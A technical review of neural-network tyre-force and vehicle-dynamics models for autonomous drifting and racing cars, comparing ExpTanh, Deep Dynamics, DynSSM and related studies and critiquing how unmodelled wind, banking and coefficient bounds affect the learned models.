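F(z) = a₁ + a₂ e^(−a₃|z|) tanh(a₄(z − a₅))

Here z is the slip. The tanh term makes the force rise and level off, and the exponential makes it fall after the peak. A very small network, with two layers of three nodes, sets the five coefficients and keeps a₃ and a₄ positive. The slip at the peak has an exact formula:

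z_peak = a₅ + (1/a₄) artanh[(√(a₃² + 4a₄²) − a₃) / (2a₄)]

The rear tyres also drive the car, so both models compute the total rear tyre force from the combined sideways and lengthwise slip. A separate network splits this force into sideways and lengthwise components, scaled so that they always combine to the total.

Djeumou and colleagues omitted the steering angle at the front axle and the sideslip angle at the rear from the network inputs, so that the built-in curve would still restrict the force. The front slip angle follows from yaw rate, speed, sideslip and steering angle, so a network that received all four could work out the slip and return any force that fitted the data.

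| Property | NODE | ExpTanh |
|---|---|---|
| The curve bends over as slip grows | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Force peaks and then falls | fitted | guaranteed |
| Rear force components combine to the total | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| The peak stays within the available grip | fitted, with a penalty | fitted, with a penalty |
| Zero slip gives zero force | fitted | fitted |
| Left and right slip give mirror-image forces | fitted | fitted |

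The second row differs because the NODE fixes how the curve bends but not how steeply it starts. A curve that is still rising at the inflection point would rise ever faster after it. The ExpTanh entries assume that a₂ has the right sign, and whether it does depends on the data. ExpTanh is also wrong at very large slip. Its force tends to a₁ on both sides, which is about zero for a symmetric front axle, whereas a real sliding tyre keeps much of its grip. The error is small at ordinary slips as long as a₃ is small.

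Djeumou and colleagues gave the penalty for exceeding the grip limit a weight of only 0.01 because they had little confidence in their estimate of the available grip, roughly 7,000 N per axle. With this weight, a force 1,000 N above the limit adds only as much to the training loss as a prediction error of 100 N.

### Results on the Toyota Supra

The test car was a heavily modified Toyota Supra. For the main comparison, the researchers used about 51 minutes of manual and autonomous driving, recorded over three months on the same surfaces in similar summer weather. The NODE took 27 minutes to train and ExpTanh took 4. The researchers compared both with a Magic Formula model fitted to the same data and a brush model tuned by hand in earlier drifting work. The errors of the two learned models clustered at least 1.5 times more densely around zero than those of the other two. The NODE was slightly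 more accurate than ExpTanh.

The closed-loop tests are stronger evidence. The researchers took an existing MPC drifting controller and changed only its tyre model. On a slalom at 31 to 45 mph, with sideslip angles of up to 43 degrees, the car followed the path up to 3.5 times more accurately with ExpTanh than with the brush model, and the steering oscillated less. The target path came from an optimisation with the brush model, so it did not favour the learned models. The NODE did slightly worse than ExpTanh, possibly because the controller used a faster neural network that approximated the NODE's solutions.

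Next, the researchers replaced the Toyo rear tyres with Bridgestones of the same size. A safety driver drove for about three minutes on an open pad, mixing ordinary cornering with drifts, and a laptop trained a new ExpTanh model in under 15 seconds. These are the root-mean-square errors on a figure-of-eight course:

| | Brush model | ExpTanh |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, Toyo tyres | 1.77 m | 0.40 m |
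| Path error, Bridgestone tyres | 2.02 m | 0.27 m |
| Sideslip error, Toyo tyres | 0.7° | 0.3° |
| Sideslip error, Bridgestone tyres | 0.6° | 0.2° |

The safety driver stopped the Bridgestone run with the brush model because the car had strayed uncomfortably far from its path. However, the comparison after the tyre change is uneven, because ExpTanh had three minutes of data from the new tyres while the brush model kept its old settings. The experiment shows that ExpTanh can be refitted quickly, but refitting the brush model to the same data might have recovered some of the difference. Djeumou and colleagues also report no run with the old ExpTanh curve on the new tyres, which would have measured how much worse a learned curve performs when the tyres change without warning.

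### A network without a built-in shape

*Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (Broadbent, Weber and colleagues, Stanford University, 2024) uses a small neural network to predict the sideways force at the front from the same quantities as the brush model, without restricting the shape of the force curve. The car was also a Toyota Supra, but it braked with its front wheels while drifting, so the front lengthwise force was no longer zero. The network learned from about 30 minutes of drifting, with force estimates from an observer, an algorithm that infers unmeasured quantities from measured ones.

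The car drifted round a 15-metre circle at 40 degrees of sideslip for three laps, braking harder on each. Once the drift was steady, the network controller's average errors were 41 per cent lower than the brush-model controller's in speed, 46 per cent lower in sideslip and 55 per cent lower in path. While the car was entering the drift, the network controller's errors were 49 per cent higher in speed and 31 per cent higher in sideslip. Broadbent and colleagues point out that less than 5 per cent of the training data came from this phase. They also suspect that the observer's delay contributed, since it matters most when the forces change quickly.

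A built-in shape might have helped where there were few measurements, because it rules out some implausible forces. It would not have corrected delayed force estimates. The two studies used different manoeuvres and differed in front braking, so comparing them does not show how much the shape itself helps.

### Other cars, tyres and surfaces

Retraining after each tyre change works only if someone knows the tyres have changed. *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024), from Toyota Research Institute, describes a controller that updates a neural network model of the car's dynamics while driving. The controller drifted a nearly unmodified Lexus LC 500 and adapted when the researchers switched the tyres. Controllers based on physical models had failed to complete the tests on the same car. If such a network models the whole car, it has no separate tyre curve to examine.

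Djeumou, Lew and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Drift Them All*, kept the physical structure of the vehicle model and learned a distribution over its parameters. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a set of parameters in small steps, guided by recent measurements. A single model drifted both the Supra and the Lexus, with different tyres and in varying road conditions. It matched models trained for a specific task and outperformed them in conditions that were not in the training data. The model adapts without retraining by generating parameters similar to those it has learned. But it infers them from the car's motion, so a steady wind could lead it to parameters for a tyre with more or less grip than the real one.

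A camera can give information about a surface before the tyres reach it, although dry asphalt and black ice may look alike. In *Beyond Semantic Classes*, Borca-Tasciuc, Sharma and Djeumou (2026) store a friction estimate and a numerical description of appearance for each patch the car has crossed. For a new patch, their software combines the estimates from similar-looking patches into a set of separate possibilities, so it does not treat a surface that may be dry or icy as having medium friction. In a racing simulation with unknown slippery regions, the controller improved over repeated laps. The stored estimates still come from the car's response, so an error caused by road banking at one patch would spread to every patch that looks the same.

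### Scaling the forces by friction

Wegrzynowski, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning dynamics models for velocity estimation in autonomous racing*, handle a change of grip with a single number. A neural network computes all the tyre forces, and the model multiplies them by a friction coefficient μ:

forces = μ × N(state, inputs)

An unscented Kalman filter estimates the car's velocity from an inertial sensor and the motor speed alone. It predicts the next state with the vehicle model, then corrects the prediction with the sensor readings. The researchers added μ to the quantities that the filter estimates, so its estimate of μ changes as the car drives.

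They recorded 52 minutes of aggressive driving with a 4.5 kg model car on four sets of tyres, two of them covered in tape to reduce grip. They then trained on one set only and tested on that set and on a taped one with about a third less friction. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate with weights that make them comparable:

| Model | Tyre used in training | Unseen tyre |
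|---|---|---|
| Single-track, Magic Formula | 0.065 | 0.489 |
| Neural network for the whole car | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| Neural tyre forces, no scaling | 0.009 | unstable |
| Neural tyre forces, scaled by μ | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| Recurrent neural network, no vehicle model | 0.008 | 0.097 |

The network for the whole car was the most accurate on the familiar tyre but three times worse than the scaled model on the unfamiliar one. The unscaled tyre model became unstable even though it kept Newton's equations, which don't correct wrong tyre forces.

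The scaling is only approximate, because it reduces the force by the same fraction at every slip. In the brush model, friction limits the peak force but barely changes the slope of the force curve at small slip. For a tyre with a stiffness of 35,000 N/rad and a peak force of 4,300 N, losing a third of the friction reduces the brush model's force at 1 degree of slip by only about 2 per cent, whereas the scaled network reduces it by a third. A value of μ estimated in gentle driving may therefore poorly predict the grip available in an emergency.

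The estimate of μ can also be used to check for wind. A steady side wind from the left makes friction look lower in left bends and higher in right bends. If the estimate changes with the direction of the bends, the likely cause is a sideways force from outside the tyres.

### Checking the drawn curve

We can plot a learned tyre model as force against slip and check the curve against known facts about tyres. Djeumou and colleagues plotted their 2023 learned curves beside the Magic Formula and the brush model, and the curves had the expected shape. For ExpTanh, the shape alone is weak evidence, because the formula produces a peak whatever the data contain.

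The size of the peak is more informative. An engineer can calculate it from the coefficients and compare it with the axle load times a plausible friction coefficient. This check finds only large errors. The 300 N that the side wind adds at one axle is about 4 per cent of a 7,000 N peak, and the friction coefficient is rarely known that precisely.

Symmetry is a sharper test because neither model enforces it. If the yaw rate, sideslip and slip angles all change sign, the sideways force should change sign and keep its size. Djeumou and colleagues found that the yaw rate shifts the centre of the front tyre curve, and suggest that the cause is camber, the tilt of the wheels, which is extreme on a drift car. Comparing left and right turns at the same speed would distinguish a shift caused by camber, which should reverse with the direction of the turn, from one caused by a steady sideways push,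 which should stay the same.

A stiffness fitted to driving data can be far below the tyre-rig value, as on the Nissan Leaf, because it includes the flex of the steering. A learned curve with a lower slope than the rig data is therefore not necessarily wrong. The peak is easier to compare, as long as the rig and the road have similar friction.

All of these checks depend on the curve restricting the model, and that restriction is easy to lose. In *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning*, Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues (2024) put ExpTanh into a simulator and trained a driving policy in it by trial and error. The policy then drifted the real Supra and Lexus at sideslip angles of up to 63 degrees without further training. In the simulator's tyre model, the network that sets the rear tyre's coefficients receives yaw rate, speed, sideslip and rear wheel speed. These inputs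 completely determine the rear slip, so the network can fit any force to any state. Holding them fixed and varying the slip still gives a smooth tyre curve, but most points on it belong to states that cannot occur.

### Wind and banking in the tyre curve

Neither the 2023 equations nor the 2024 simulator has a term for wind or banking, so these forces can only enter through the learned parts. How much they distort the tyre curve depends on the route. On a closed circuit such as a figure-of-eight, most of the effect of a steady wind becomes scatter, and some of that scatter would end up in the 2024 simulator's learned noise term, which depends on the car's state. On a slalom driven in one direction, the left-hand drifts have one range of headings and the right-hand drifts another. The wind then changes the two halves of the tyre curve differently, so the car appears to have better tyres on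 one side.

A slope has the same effect as a constant wind. If every bend in the data is banked towards the inside, gravity helps the car turn and the inferred tyre forces are too large. The resulting curve is smooth and symmetric, so the symmetry test does not detect the error. A controller using this curve on a flat road would overestimate the tyres' grip.

Three minutes of training data usually covers only one wind condition and one stretch of road, which makes it harder to detect whether the fitted tyre curve includes effects of those conditions. A second recording with the same tyres, on another day or another surface, would help. If the fitted curve changes, some of the original curve came from the conditions.

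## Deep Dynamics: a network that sets the physical coefficients within bounds

The drifting models build in the shape of the tyre curve but only loosely limit its height. In *Deep Dynamics*, Chrosniak, Ning and Behl (2023) keep the Magic Formula and use a neural network to set its coefficients, each within a range they consider physically possible. They developed the model at the University of Virginia for full-size driverless race cars and published the work in a journal in 2024.

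### Coefficients without limits

Kim, Lee and Lee (2022) had already used a network to set Magic Formula coefficients in *Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving*. From the last four states and inputs, their Deep Pacejka Model outputs nine numbers: B, C, D and E for each axle, and the total lengthwise force. The Magic Formula and the single-track equations turn these into the next state, and training compares only predicted and measured motion.

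The researchers trained the network on 70 minutes of simulated driving, on roads with seven levels of friction. The model's sideways tyre forces closely matched the simulator's, although the network had never received any force data. Kim and colleagues describe no wind or banking in these drives, so the coefficients had little to represent besides the tyres.

They also used the model to warn of low grip. When the ratio of rear sideways force to rear slip angle dropped, the controller slowed the car. On a circular track with a friction coefficient of 0.45, the car completed all ten laps with this warning and two without it. On a real road, a side wind would distort this ratio, as it distorts the friction estimate of Wegrzynowski and colleagues.

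The Deep Pacejka Model doesn't limit the nine numbers. When Chrosniak and colleagues trained it on data from a real race car, one version had an average C of 12.4 for the front axle, which makes the tyre force swing between left and right as slip grows. The average coefficients also gave the front axle a positive stiffness and the rear axle a negative one, so at small slip one axle pushed the wrong way.

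### The Physics Guard

Deep Dynamics estimates 17 coefficients. Each axle has six: B, C, D and E, plus a shift G in the slip angle and a shift K in the force. The two shifts allow a tyre to produce some force when it points straight ahead. Four more coefficients describe the drivetrain, rolling resistance and air drag, and the last is the yaw inertia. The model treats the mass and the distances to the axles as known, because they can be measured in a garage.

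A recurrent network, which processes samples in order and carries a memory from one to the next, reads the last 15 samples of the car's velocities, throttle and steering. At 25 samples a second, this covers 0.6 seconds. For each coefficient the network produces a number z, which can have any value, and a final layer called the Physics Guard converts it:

coefficient = lowest + σ(z) × (highest − lowest), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

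Because σ always lies between 0 and 1, the coefficient cannot leave its range. The range for the yaw inertia is 500 to 2,000 kg m², so z = 0 gives 1,250 and z = 3 gives about 1,930. The single-track equations then compute the velocities 0.04 seconds later, and training minimises

loss = ⅓ [(error in v_x)² + (error in v_y)² + (error in r)²]

The formula adds errors in metres per second to errors in radians per second without rescaling them. On the real car, the yaw-rate errors are numerically about a quarter of those in sideways speed, so they contribute about a fifteenth as much to the total.

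The tyre ranges come from an earlier publication on tyre fitting. For the inertia, Chrosniak and colleagues set the bounds at half and twice an estimate of 1,000 kg m² from Dallara, the car's manufacturer. They set the bounds for drag and rolling resistance the same way, using published estimates.

When a controller uses the model, the network estimates the coefficients once per planning step and the controller holds them constant over the whole horizon. This keeps the network out of the optimisation and makes the method fast enough to run in real time. The equations assume that steering and throttle act without delay and that the road is flat, "despite the banking on real-world racetracks".

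### Tests on a race car and in a simulator

The real data come from a car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for driverless race cars. Chrosniak and colleagues trained on 13,418 samples, about nine minutes, from the Putnam Park road course in Indianapolis. They tested on 10,606 samples, about seven minutes, from the banked oval of the Las Vegas Motor Speedway. The baseline was the Deep Pacejka Model, which needs the yaw inertia as an input, so they trained it with the estimated value and with values 20 per cent higher and lower. The table gives the best of the three versions for each measure:

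| Open-loop test in Las Vegas | Deep Pacejka Model | Deep Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, one-step error | 0.034 m/s | 0.031 m/s |
| Sideways speed, one-step error | 0.131 m/s | 0.073 m/s |
| Yaw rate, one-step error | 0.032 rad/s | 0.019 rad/s |
| Final displacement error after 0.6 s | 0.55 m | 0.38 m |

Deep Dynamics is clearly better than its predecessor on a track it has not seen. However, its error of 0.073 m/s over one step is an acceleration error of 1.8 m/s², which an unmodelled bank of 11 degrees would cause by itself. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline. When Holle reran the test, holding the car's velocities constant predicted its position better than Deep Dynamics did, even over 0.6 seconds.

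The simulated results look far better. In a simulator of a 1:43-scale race car, Deep Dynamics had a one-step error in sideways speed of 0.0002 m/s, against 0.089 m/s for the best Deep Pacejka version. It also recovered the true coefficients almost exactly. For example, it estimated the front B as 5.566, and the simulator used 5.579. But the simulator uses the same kind of coefficients that the network estimates, and Chrosniak and colleagues set several of the ranges by halving and doubling the true values. On a real car, nobody knows whether the ranges contain the right values or whether the equations account for every force.

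The closed-loop test was a single lap in the same simulator. With Deep Dynamics the car took 5.38 seconds and stayed on the track, while with the Deep Pacejka versions it took 5.94 to 6.16 seconds and left the track two or three times. Part of the difference may come from the controllers. MPC set both steering and throttle for Deep Dynamics, but the Deep Pacejka Model has no drivetrain equations, so a simple feedback controller set the throttle.

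### DynSSM: a correction after the bounded physics

*DynSSM* (May 2026), from the University of Dayton, keeps the bounded coefficients and adds a learned correction to the output. One part of its network follows slow changes in the car's behaviour and another follows quick ones. Together they move the coefficients away from nominal values, within fixed ranges, and training penalises large moves. The tyre forces also grow and shrink with the load on each axle. The single-track equations produce a prediction, and the model then adds

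correction = λ × s × g × n

Here n is the output of a second network, g is a gate between 0 and 1, s is a typical size for a change in that velocity, and λ sets the overall strength. Training also penalises large corrections for the miniature simulated car but not for the full-size car, where the correction can account for as much of the prediction as lowers the error.

The researchers trained versions with parts removed and compared their one-step errors in Las Vegas:

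| Version | Sideways speed (m/s) | Yaw rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficients, no correction | 0.124 | 0.044 |
| Bounded coefficients only | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Correction only | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.019 | 0.007 |

The coefficients remove most of the error in sideways speed, but for yaw rate the correction alone gives a lower error than the coefficients alone. The physical part of the model therefore represents the car's rotation poorly, and a term with no physical meaning compensates for that error.

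The researchers also retrained Deep Dynamics on the same data. DynSSM's one-step error in sideways speed was 74 per cent lower than the retrained model's, but its final displacement error after 0.6 seconds was only 19 per cent lower, and its average displacement error over that period only 3 per cent lower.

### In range, but wrong together

The Physics Guard sets each coefficient separately, as Fang and Yu (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Hybrid Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Vehicle Dynamics Model Estimation*, point out. The behaviour of a tyre depends on combinations of coefficients. At small slip only the product B × C × D matters, because it is the cornering stiffness. Consider two tyres with C = 1.3 and E = 0, whose B and D both lie well inside the ranges of Deep Dynamics (5 to 30 for B, and 100 to 10,000 N for D):

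| | Tyre 1 | Tyre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 20 |
| D | 6,000 N | 3,000 N |
| Cornering stiffness, B × C × D | 78,000 N/rad | 78,000 N/rad |
| Force at 1 degree of slip | 1,340 N | 1,270 N |
| Force at 8 degrees of slip | 5,660 N | 3,000 N |

In gentle driving, the forces from the two tyres differ by about 70 N per axle, which would be too small to detect through the sensor noise. At the limit, tyre 1 has twice the grip of tyre 2. A 1,500 kg car can take a bend of 50-metre radius at about 20 m/s with tyre 1 on both axles, and at about 14 m/s with tyre 2. A network trained on gentle driving could output the coefficients of either tyre, and a controller that assumed tyre 1 when the car had tyre 2 would plan to enter the bend much too fast.

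The ranges hardly restrict the product of B, C and D either. This stiffness can be anywhere from 250 to 600,000 N/rad.

The fits to real data have the same problem. Deep Dynamics estimated the race car's average yaw inertia at 1,938 kg m², almost at the upper limit of 2,000 and nearly twice Dallara's estimate. DynSSM, with the same range, estimated 1,999.7. Holle's single-track model, fitted to recordings from the same road course, gave 868.

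A rough calculation suggests that 1,938 is too high, even though it lies in a range labelled physical, and that the other value is closer. With the mass of 803 kg and the axle distances that Holle uses, the inertia would be about 1,750 if all the mass sat directly over the two axles. A race car carries much of its mass between them, which makes the inertia lower. Steering delay may be one cause of the high value, because the equations leave it out and a larger inertia imitates it by making the model turn more slowly. The supposedly known values may also contribute, since Holle puts 44 per cent of the weight on the front axle and notes that the Deep Dynamics configuration puts 58 per cent there.

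The simulator allows a cleaner check because the true coefficients are known. The miniature car's front C is 1.2, well within the range of 0.5 to 2, but DynSSM settled at 0.508, close to the lower limit. When C is below 1, the Magic Formula has no peak, so the force keeps rising slightly as the tyre slides more. Even so, DynSSM predicted the car's sideways speed slightly better than Deep Dynamics did in the same comparison.

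A coefficient that sits at its limit is at least a useful warning. Fang and Yu found that this happened in Deep Dynamics with the original ranges on the real race-car data. They filtered the data and set new ranges, and the validation loss fell by about half when they trained on 90 per cent of the samples. The new ranges can't explain the whole drop, because the new version's loss was measured against the filtered, smoother data.

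One of the new ranges, for the force shift K, is hard to justify physically. It runs from −2,000 to 300 N at each axle, whereas the old range was ±300 N. At the lower limit, the two axles together would push the car sideways with 4,000 N at zero slip, about half its weight. A limit no longer tests the fit if engineers move it whenever the fit reaches it.

### A missing force inside the ranges

Even within the original ranges, the coefficients can explain the 600 N side wind from the earlier examples. K can account for practically all of the 300 N at each axle, or, in the left-hand bend, lowering B from 10 to about 8.6 on both axles would explain the missing force. The network re-estimates the coefficients from each 0.6 seconds of driving, so they can also follow a force that comes and goes.

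The coefficients can absorb the effect of banking in the same way. Gravity pulls an 803 kg car sideways with a force of 600 N on a slope of about 4 degrees, so K alone could absorb a gentle bank, but the other coefficients would have to absorb part of a steeper one. DynSSM's force shifts on the real car average about 160 N at both axles, with the same sign. A sideways push from outside the tyres would produce this pattern, but so could asymmetric tyres or wheel alignment, and the coefficients are not enough to identify the cause.

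Holding the coefficients constant over the horizon adds another error. For example, when the car is about to leave a banked bend for a flat straight, the coefficients estimated in the bend include the effect of gravity, and the controller applies them to the straight until the next estimate.

The bounds exclude absurd tyres such as those of the Deep Pacejka Model, and they cap the predicted force. With D at most 10,000 N and K at most 300 N per axle, the model can never predict more than about 2.6 g of sideways acceleration from the tyres of an 803 kg car. This prevents wild predictions but is far from showing that the model is right. Limits could also apply to combinations of coefficients, for example by keeping the stiffness B × C × D near the value from a tyre test, C above 1, and D consistent with the load on the axle. This would rule out many of the wrong sets above, though a 600 N wind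 force would still fit within the limits. Leal Filho and Fröhlich instead assess the response of Deep Dynamics as a whole, using a test based on Fisher information.

### Would a controller expose the error?

Closed-loop tests can catch some bad models. In the simulated laps for DynSSM, the versions with fixed coefficients left the track. But a version with no physical equations, only a network that predicted the next state, finished in 4.94 seconds, compared with 4.88 for the full model, so a fast lap is weak evidence that the coefficients are right.

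*CAPE* (June 2026), from the same group in Dayton, is a broader test. It pairs three learned models with five controllers on the 1:43-scale car. The models are the Deep Pacejka Model, Deep Dynamics and the group's own Enhanced Physics Model, which has bounded coefficients and adds load transfer and actuator behaviour. Three of the controllers are versions of MPC, and the other two react to the tracking error without predicting ahead. The researchers added sensor noise, a steering delay, random crosswind and errors in mass and grip, and raised the noise in eleven steps.

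With the three MPC controllers, the Enhanced Physics Model completed all 33 runs, while Deep Dynamics failed 12 and the Deep Pacejka Model failed more than half. With adaptive MPC, the Enhanced Physics Model averaged 5.82 seconds per lap. Deep Dynamics averaged 8.80 seconds when each failed lap was counted as 15, and about 6.5 over the laps it completed. It failed at noise levels 1.5, 4 and 4.5 but finished at level 5, so chance probably affects single results a good deal.

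The larger problem is that each learned model also simulates the car. A controller that uses the Enhanced Physics Model drives a simulated car that obeys the same model, apart from the added disturbances. The test therefore measures how easily MPC can control each simulated car, and if a model had the wrong yaw inertia, its car would have the same wrong inertia. With the two controllers that make no predictions, Deep Dynamics had slightly smaller tracking errors than the Enhanced Physics Model at noise level 1.

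The paper also tested the controller with one model while simulating the car with another. With this mismatch, tracking got worse and the car left the track. The best pair used the Enhanced Physics Model for both, as one would expect when the controller's model matches the simulated car.

The crosswind in *CAPE* is also easier to handle than a real one. The simulation draws a new random sideways push every 0.02 seconds, and these pushes partly cancel over the controller's horizon. The force from a steady wind would not cancel, and the coefficients could absorb it.

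## A test of Deep Dynamics with wind, banking, bumps, roll and tyre temperature

The crosswind in *CAPE* tests whether a controller can cope with a disturbance, but not how a missing force affects the learned model. Leal Filho and Fröhlich studied that effect in January 2026. They compared a trained copy of Deep Dynamics, the network that sets the single-track model's coefficients within bounds, with physical equations that also included wind, banking, bumps, body roll or tyre temperature.

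The test compared sensitivities rather than paths, because a model can reproduce a recorded path closely and still be wrong about what happens when a gust or a steering correction moves the car slightly off it. A controller relies on the model to predict whether such a deviation will grow or die away.

### The Jacobian and the Fisher-information measure

The Jacobian, A, is a matrix that holds a model's sensitivities at one moment. Each entry tells how much one rate of change shifts when one state variable changes a little. With linear tyres and a constant forward speed, the single-track model has two state variables left, sideways speed and yaw rate, so A has four entries:

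| | Change in v_y | Change in r |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on dv_y/dt | −(C_f + C_r) / (m v_x) | (l_r C_r − l_f C_f) / (m v_x) − v_x |
| Effect on dr/dt | (l_r C_r − l_f C_f) / (I_z v_x) | −(l_f² C_f + l_r² C_r) / (I_z v_x) |

For example, take a 1,500 kg car at 20 m/s with a stiffness of 75,000 N/rad at each axle, both axles 1.4 m from the centre of gravity, and a yaw inertia of 2,940 kg m². Written row by row, its Jacobian is

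A = [[−5, −20], [0, −5]]

The first −5 means that an extra 0.1 m/s of sideways speed causes a sideways acceleration of −0.5 m/s². The disturbance therefore shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size in 0.2 seconds.

Leal Filho and Fröhlich reduce this matrix to a single number, which Sahbani, Das and Green (2023), in *Classical Fisher information for differentiable dynamical systems*, had proposed for mechanical systems without random noise:

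g = 4(uᵀAᵀAu − (uᵀAu)²)

The vector u has length 1 and gives the direction of a small difference between two states. Au is the rate at which that difference changes. The first term in the brackets is the squared length of Au, and the second removes the part of Au along u, which only changes the difference's length. The remainder measures how fast the difference changes direction.

If two copies of the example car differ only in sideways speed, then u = (1, 0) and Au = (−5, 0), so g = 4(25 − 25) = 0. If they differ only in yaw rate, then u = (0, 1) and Au = (−20, −5), so g = 4(425 − 25) = 1,600. The second value is large because a difference in yaw rate quickly produces a difference in sideways speed.

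The name comes from statistics, where Fisher information measures how much can be learned about an unknown parameter from data. The measure here has a similar mathematical form but doesn't use data or probabilities.

Unless they state otherwise, Leal Filho and Fröhlich point u in the direction the state is moving. They call a learned model faithful if the squared difference between its g and the reference equations' g, summed over the operating range, stays below a tolerance. They give no value for the tolerance and report their results as plotted curves.

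### Three ways of training on a simple model

Before turning to Deep Dynamics, they tried the measure on the kinematic model, which has no tyre slip. They trained physics-informed neural networks, whose training penalises any departure from known equations. The simulated car had a wheelbase of 2.5 m and followed a circle of 20 m radius for 31 seconds. For each of three training methods they show the five best networks:

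- **Equations only.** The training error fell smoothly, and the networks' g almost coincided with that of the equations.
- **Equations and simulated driving data.** The training error oscillated more. Most networks stayed close to the correct g, with small gaps where the equations are strongly nonlinear.
- **Matching whole trajectories, with the equations as an extra penalty.** The final training error was about the same as with the second method, but g was further off, above all in tight curves and quick changes of heading.

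The last result is the most useful in the study, because two methods reached a similar training error but one learned the sensitivities less well. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) reports a similar difference for other dynamical systems. In three test cases, networks trained on rates of change had Jacobian errors 3 to 9 times lower than networks trained on trajectories, although neither kind of training used Jacobian data.

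The simulated data came from the same equations as the penalty, so none of these networks had to account for a missing force, and any gap in g came from the training. The circle is also an easy test, because a network that turns at the right rate will pass. For a kinematic car at constant speed v and yaw rate r, g along the direction of motion is 4v²r² / (v² + r²). At 5 m/s on the 20 m circle this is 0.249, and four times the squared yaw rate is 0.250. The sampled headings lie within 30 degrees of straight ahead, but a car on a circle passes through all 360, so extrapolation may explain some of the gaps.

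### Five forces added to the equations

For the second part of the study, the reference was the dynamic single-track model with Magic Formula tyres, plus one disturbance.

**Wind.** The added force is ½ρScv², the formula from the earlier side-wind example, where S is the side area. When the car's sideways speed was low, the network's g stayed close to the reference. At higher sideways speeds, the reference rose sharply but the network's g did not. Leal Filho and Fröhlich conclude that the measure detects missing physics, and that the network partly compensated for the wind by adjusting its tyre coefficients.

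The size of that rise is surprising. A force affects the Jacobian only if it depends on the state, because a constant force disappears on differentiation. The wind force depends slightly on the state, because the car's sideways motion changes the speed of the air against its side. With the values from the earlier example (S = 4 m², c = 1, v = 16 m/s), the force changes by 77 N for each 1 m/s of sideways speed. On a 1,500 kg car, that changes the first entry of the Jacobian by 0.05, or 1 per cent of the −5 that comes from the tyres. So the 600 N wind force barely affects the Jacobian, even though it is 13 per cent of the cornering force. The study gives no wind speed, area or coefficient, so it is hard to know how strong a wind produced the sharp rise.

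The formula is also too simple for a moving car. Brandt (2021), in *Driving stability of passenger vehicles under crosswinds*, starts from the air that meets the car, which is a combination of the wind and the car's own speed. The angle of this air is roughly w/v_x for a crosswind w, the side-force coefficient grows in proportion to the angle, and the force grows with the square of the air speed. Together these give

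F = K w (v_x + w²/v_x)

where K collects the constants. In a 7 m/s crosswind, going from 70 to 140 km/h raises this force by about 80 per cent. Leal Filho and Fröhlich's formula has no separate term for driving speed. It also has no turning effect, although on most cars the air pushes ahead of the middle of the car and turns the nose away from the wind.

Banking the road at an angle β adds a force of mg sin β. The network's g stayed close to the reference apart from a small offset. Leal Filho and Fröhlich suggest that the tyre coefficients had absorbed part of the gravity force, and they judge banking negligible under their test conditions.

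The small gap would appear with any network, though, because the banking force depends on none of the state variables. At a given state, the Jacobian is the same on a steep bank as on a flat road, and only the direction u changes. A measure built on the Jacobian therefore detects banking poorly, even where banking is one of the largest missing forces, as on an oval.

Bumps add a vertical force k z + c ż, the force of a spring and damper compressed by z. This force affects cornering only through the load on the tyres. The study gives no equation for that effect, and no bump height or stiffness. The network's curve had the right general shape but a clear offset. Leal Filho and Fröhlich rank bumps as the most influential of the five disturbances.

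Leal Filho and Fröhlich describe the roll moment as k φ + c φ̇, where φ is the roll angle, and account for load transfer by making the cornering stiffness depend on φ. The network followed the general trend but with large spikes. The explanation for the spikes is inconsistent. In their results, Leal Filho and Fröhlich attribute them to the absence of roll from the single-track model, but in their conclusion they use roll as an example of a disturbance that the model represents explicitly.

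**Tyre temperature.** The friction coefficient becomes

μ = μ₀(1 − e^(−k(T − T₀)))

and the sideways force is μ times the load. The network's g stayed close to the reference with a steady offset, which Leal Filho and Fröhlich read as systematic compensation for a slowly changing grip. Under this formula a tyre has no grip at all at T₀ and only gains grip as it warms up, whereas real tyres lose grip when they overheat.

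### A reference with the force and a network without it

Leal Filho and Fröhlich list as a contribution that the measure helps "visualize how the PINN captures unmodeled physical forces" (a PINN is a physics-informed neural network). Their experiment can't show this, because they added the forces to the reference equations and not to the network's training data. They write that the network's estimate doesn't account for the wind term. Any difference in sensitivity between a model with a force and one without it shows that the second model lacks the force, but doesn't indicate whether a network trained in real wind would learn the wind or absorb it into its tyre coefficients.

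To find out, one would need two networks and two references:

| | Network trained on calm data | Network trained on windy data |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference without wind** | Error of the network itself | How far the wind changed what the network learned |
| **Reference with wind** | Effect of a missing force | Whether the learned effect behaves like wind |

The study fills in only the bottom left cell, once for each of its five disturbances. Filling in the bottom right cell would test whether a correction had captured a force. The top left cell matters too, because all five of the study's plots include a disturbance, and some of the gaps may have existed before any force was added. This seems most likely for the small steady offsets under banking and tyre temperature.

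The study's results must come from the version of Deep Dynamics for a simulated car at 1:43 scale, although its account of the training refers to the 13,418 samples from the full-size Indy car. The coefficients it lists as true are the ones Chrosniak and colleagues give for the miniature car. The network also estimates the rear tyre's peak force at 0.18 N, while the full-size version cannot output a peak force below 100 N.

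Chrosniak and colleagues kept the simulated car's coefficients constant. Its tyres did not warm up or wear, so a network trained on its laps had no temperature changes to compensate for. The offset in the tyre temperature test more likely comes from how the reference was altered, or from an error the network had anyway.

### Five tables with the same numbers

Leal Filho and Fröhlich's second line of evidence is the list of coefficients that the network estimated. They print one table for each disturbance, showing the coefficients that deviate most from the true ones. They write that the deviations under bumps are significantly larger than under wind and banking, because bumps disturb the tyre forces directly. The printed numbers don't support this:

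| Coefficient | True value | Estimate under wind and banking | Estimate under bumps, roll and tyre temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front C | 1.200 | 1.169 | 1.169 |
| Front B | 5.579 | 5.700 | 5.700 |
| Front E | −0.083 | −0.152 | −0.152 |
| Rear C | 1.269 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| Rear B | 5.385 | 6.228 | 6.228 |
| Rear E | −0.019 | −0.293 | −0.293 |
| Rear D | 0.174 | not listed | 0.181 |

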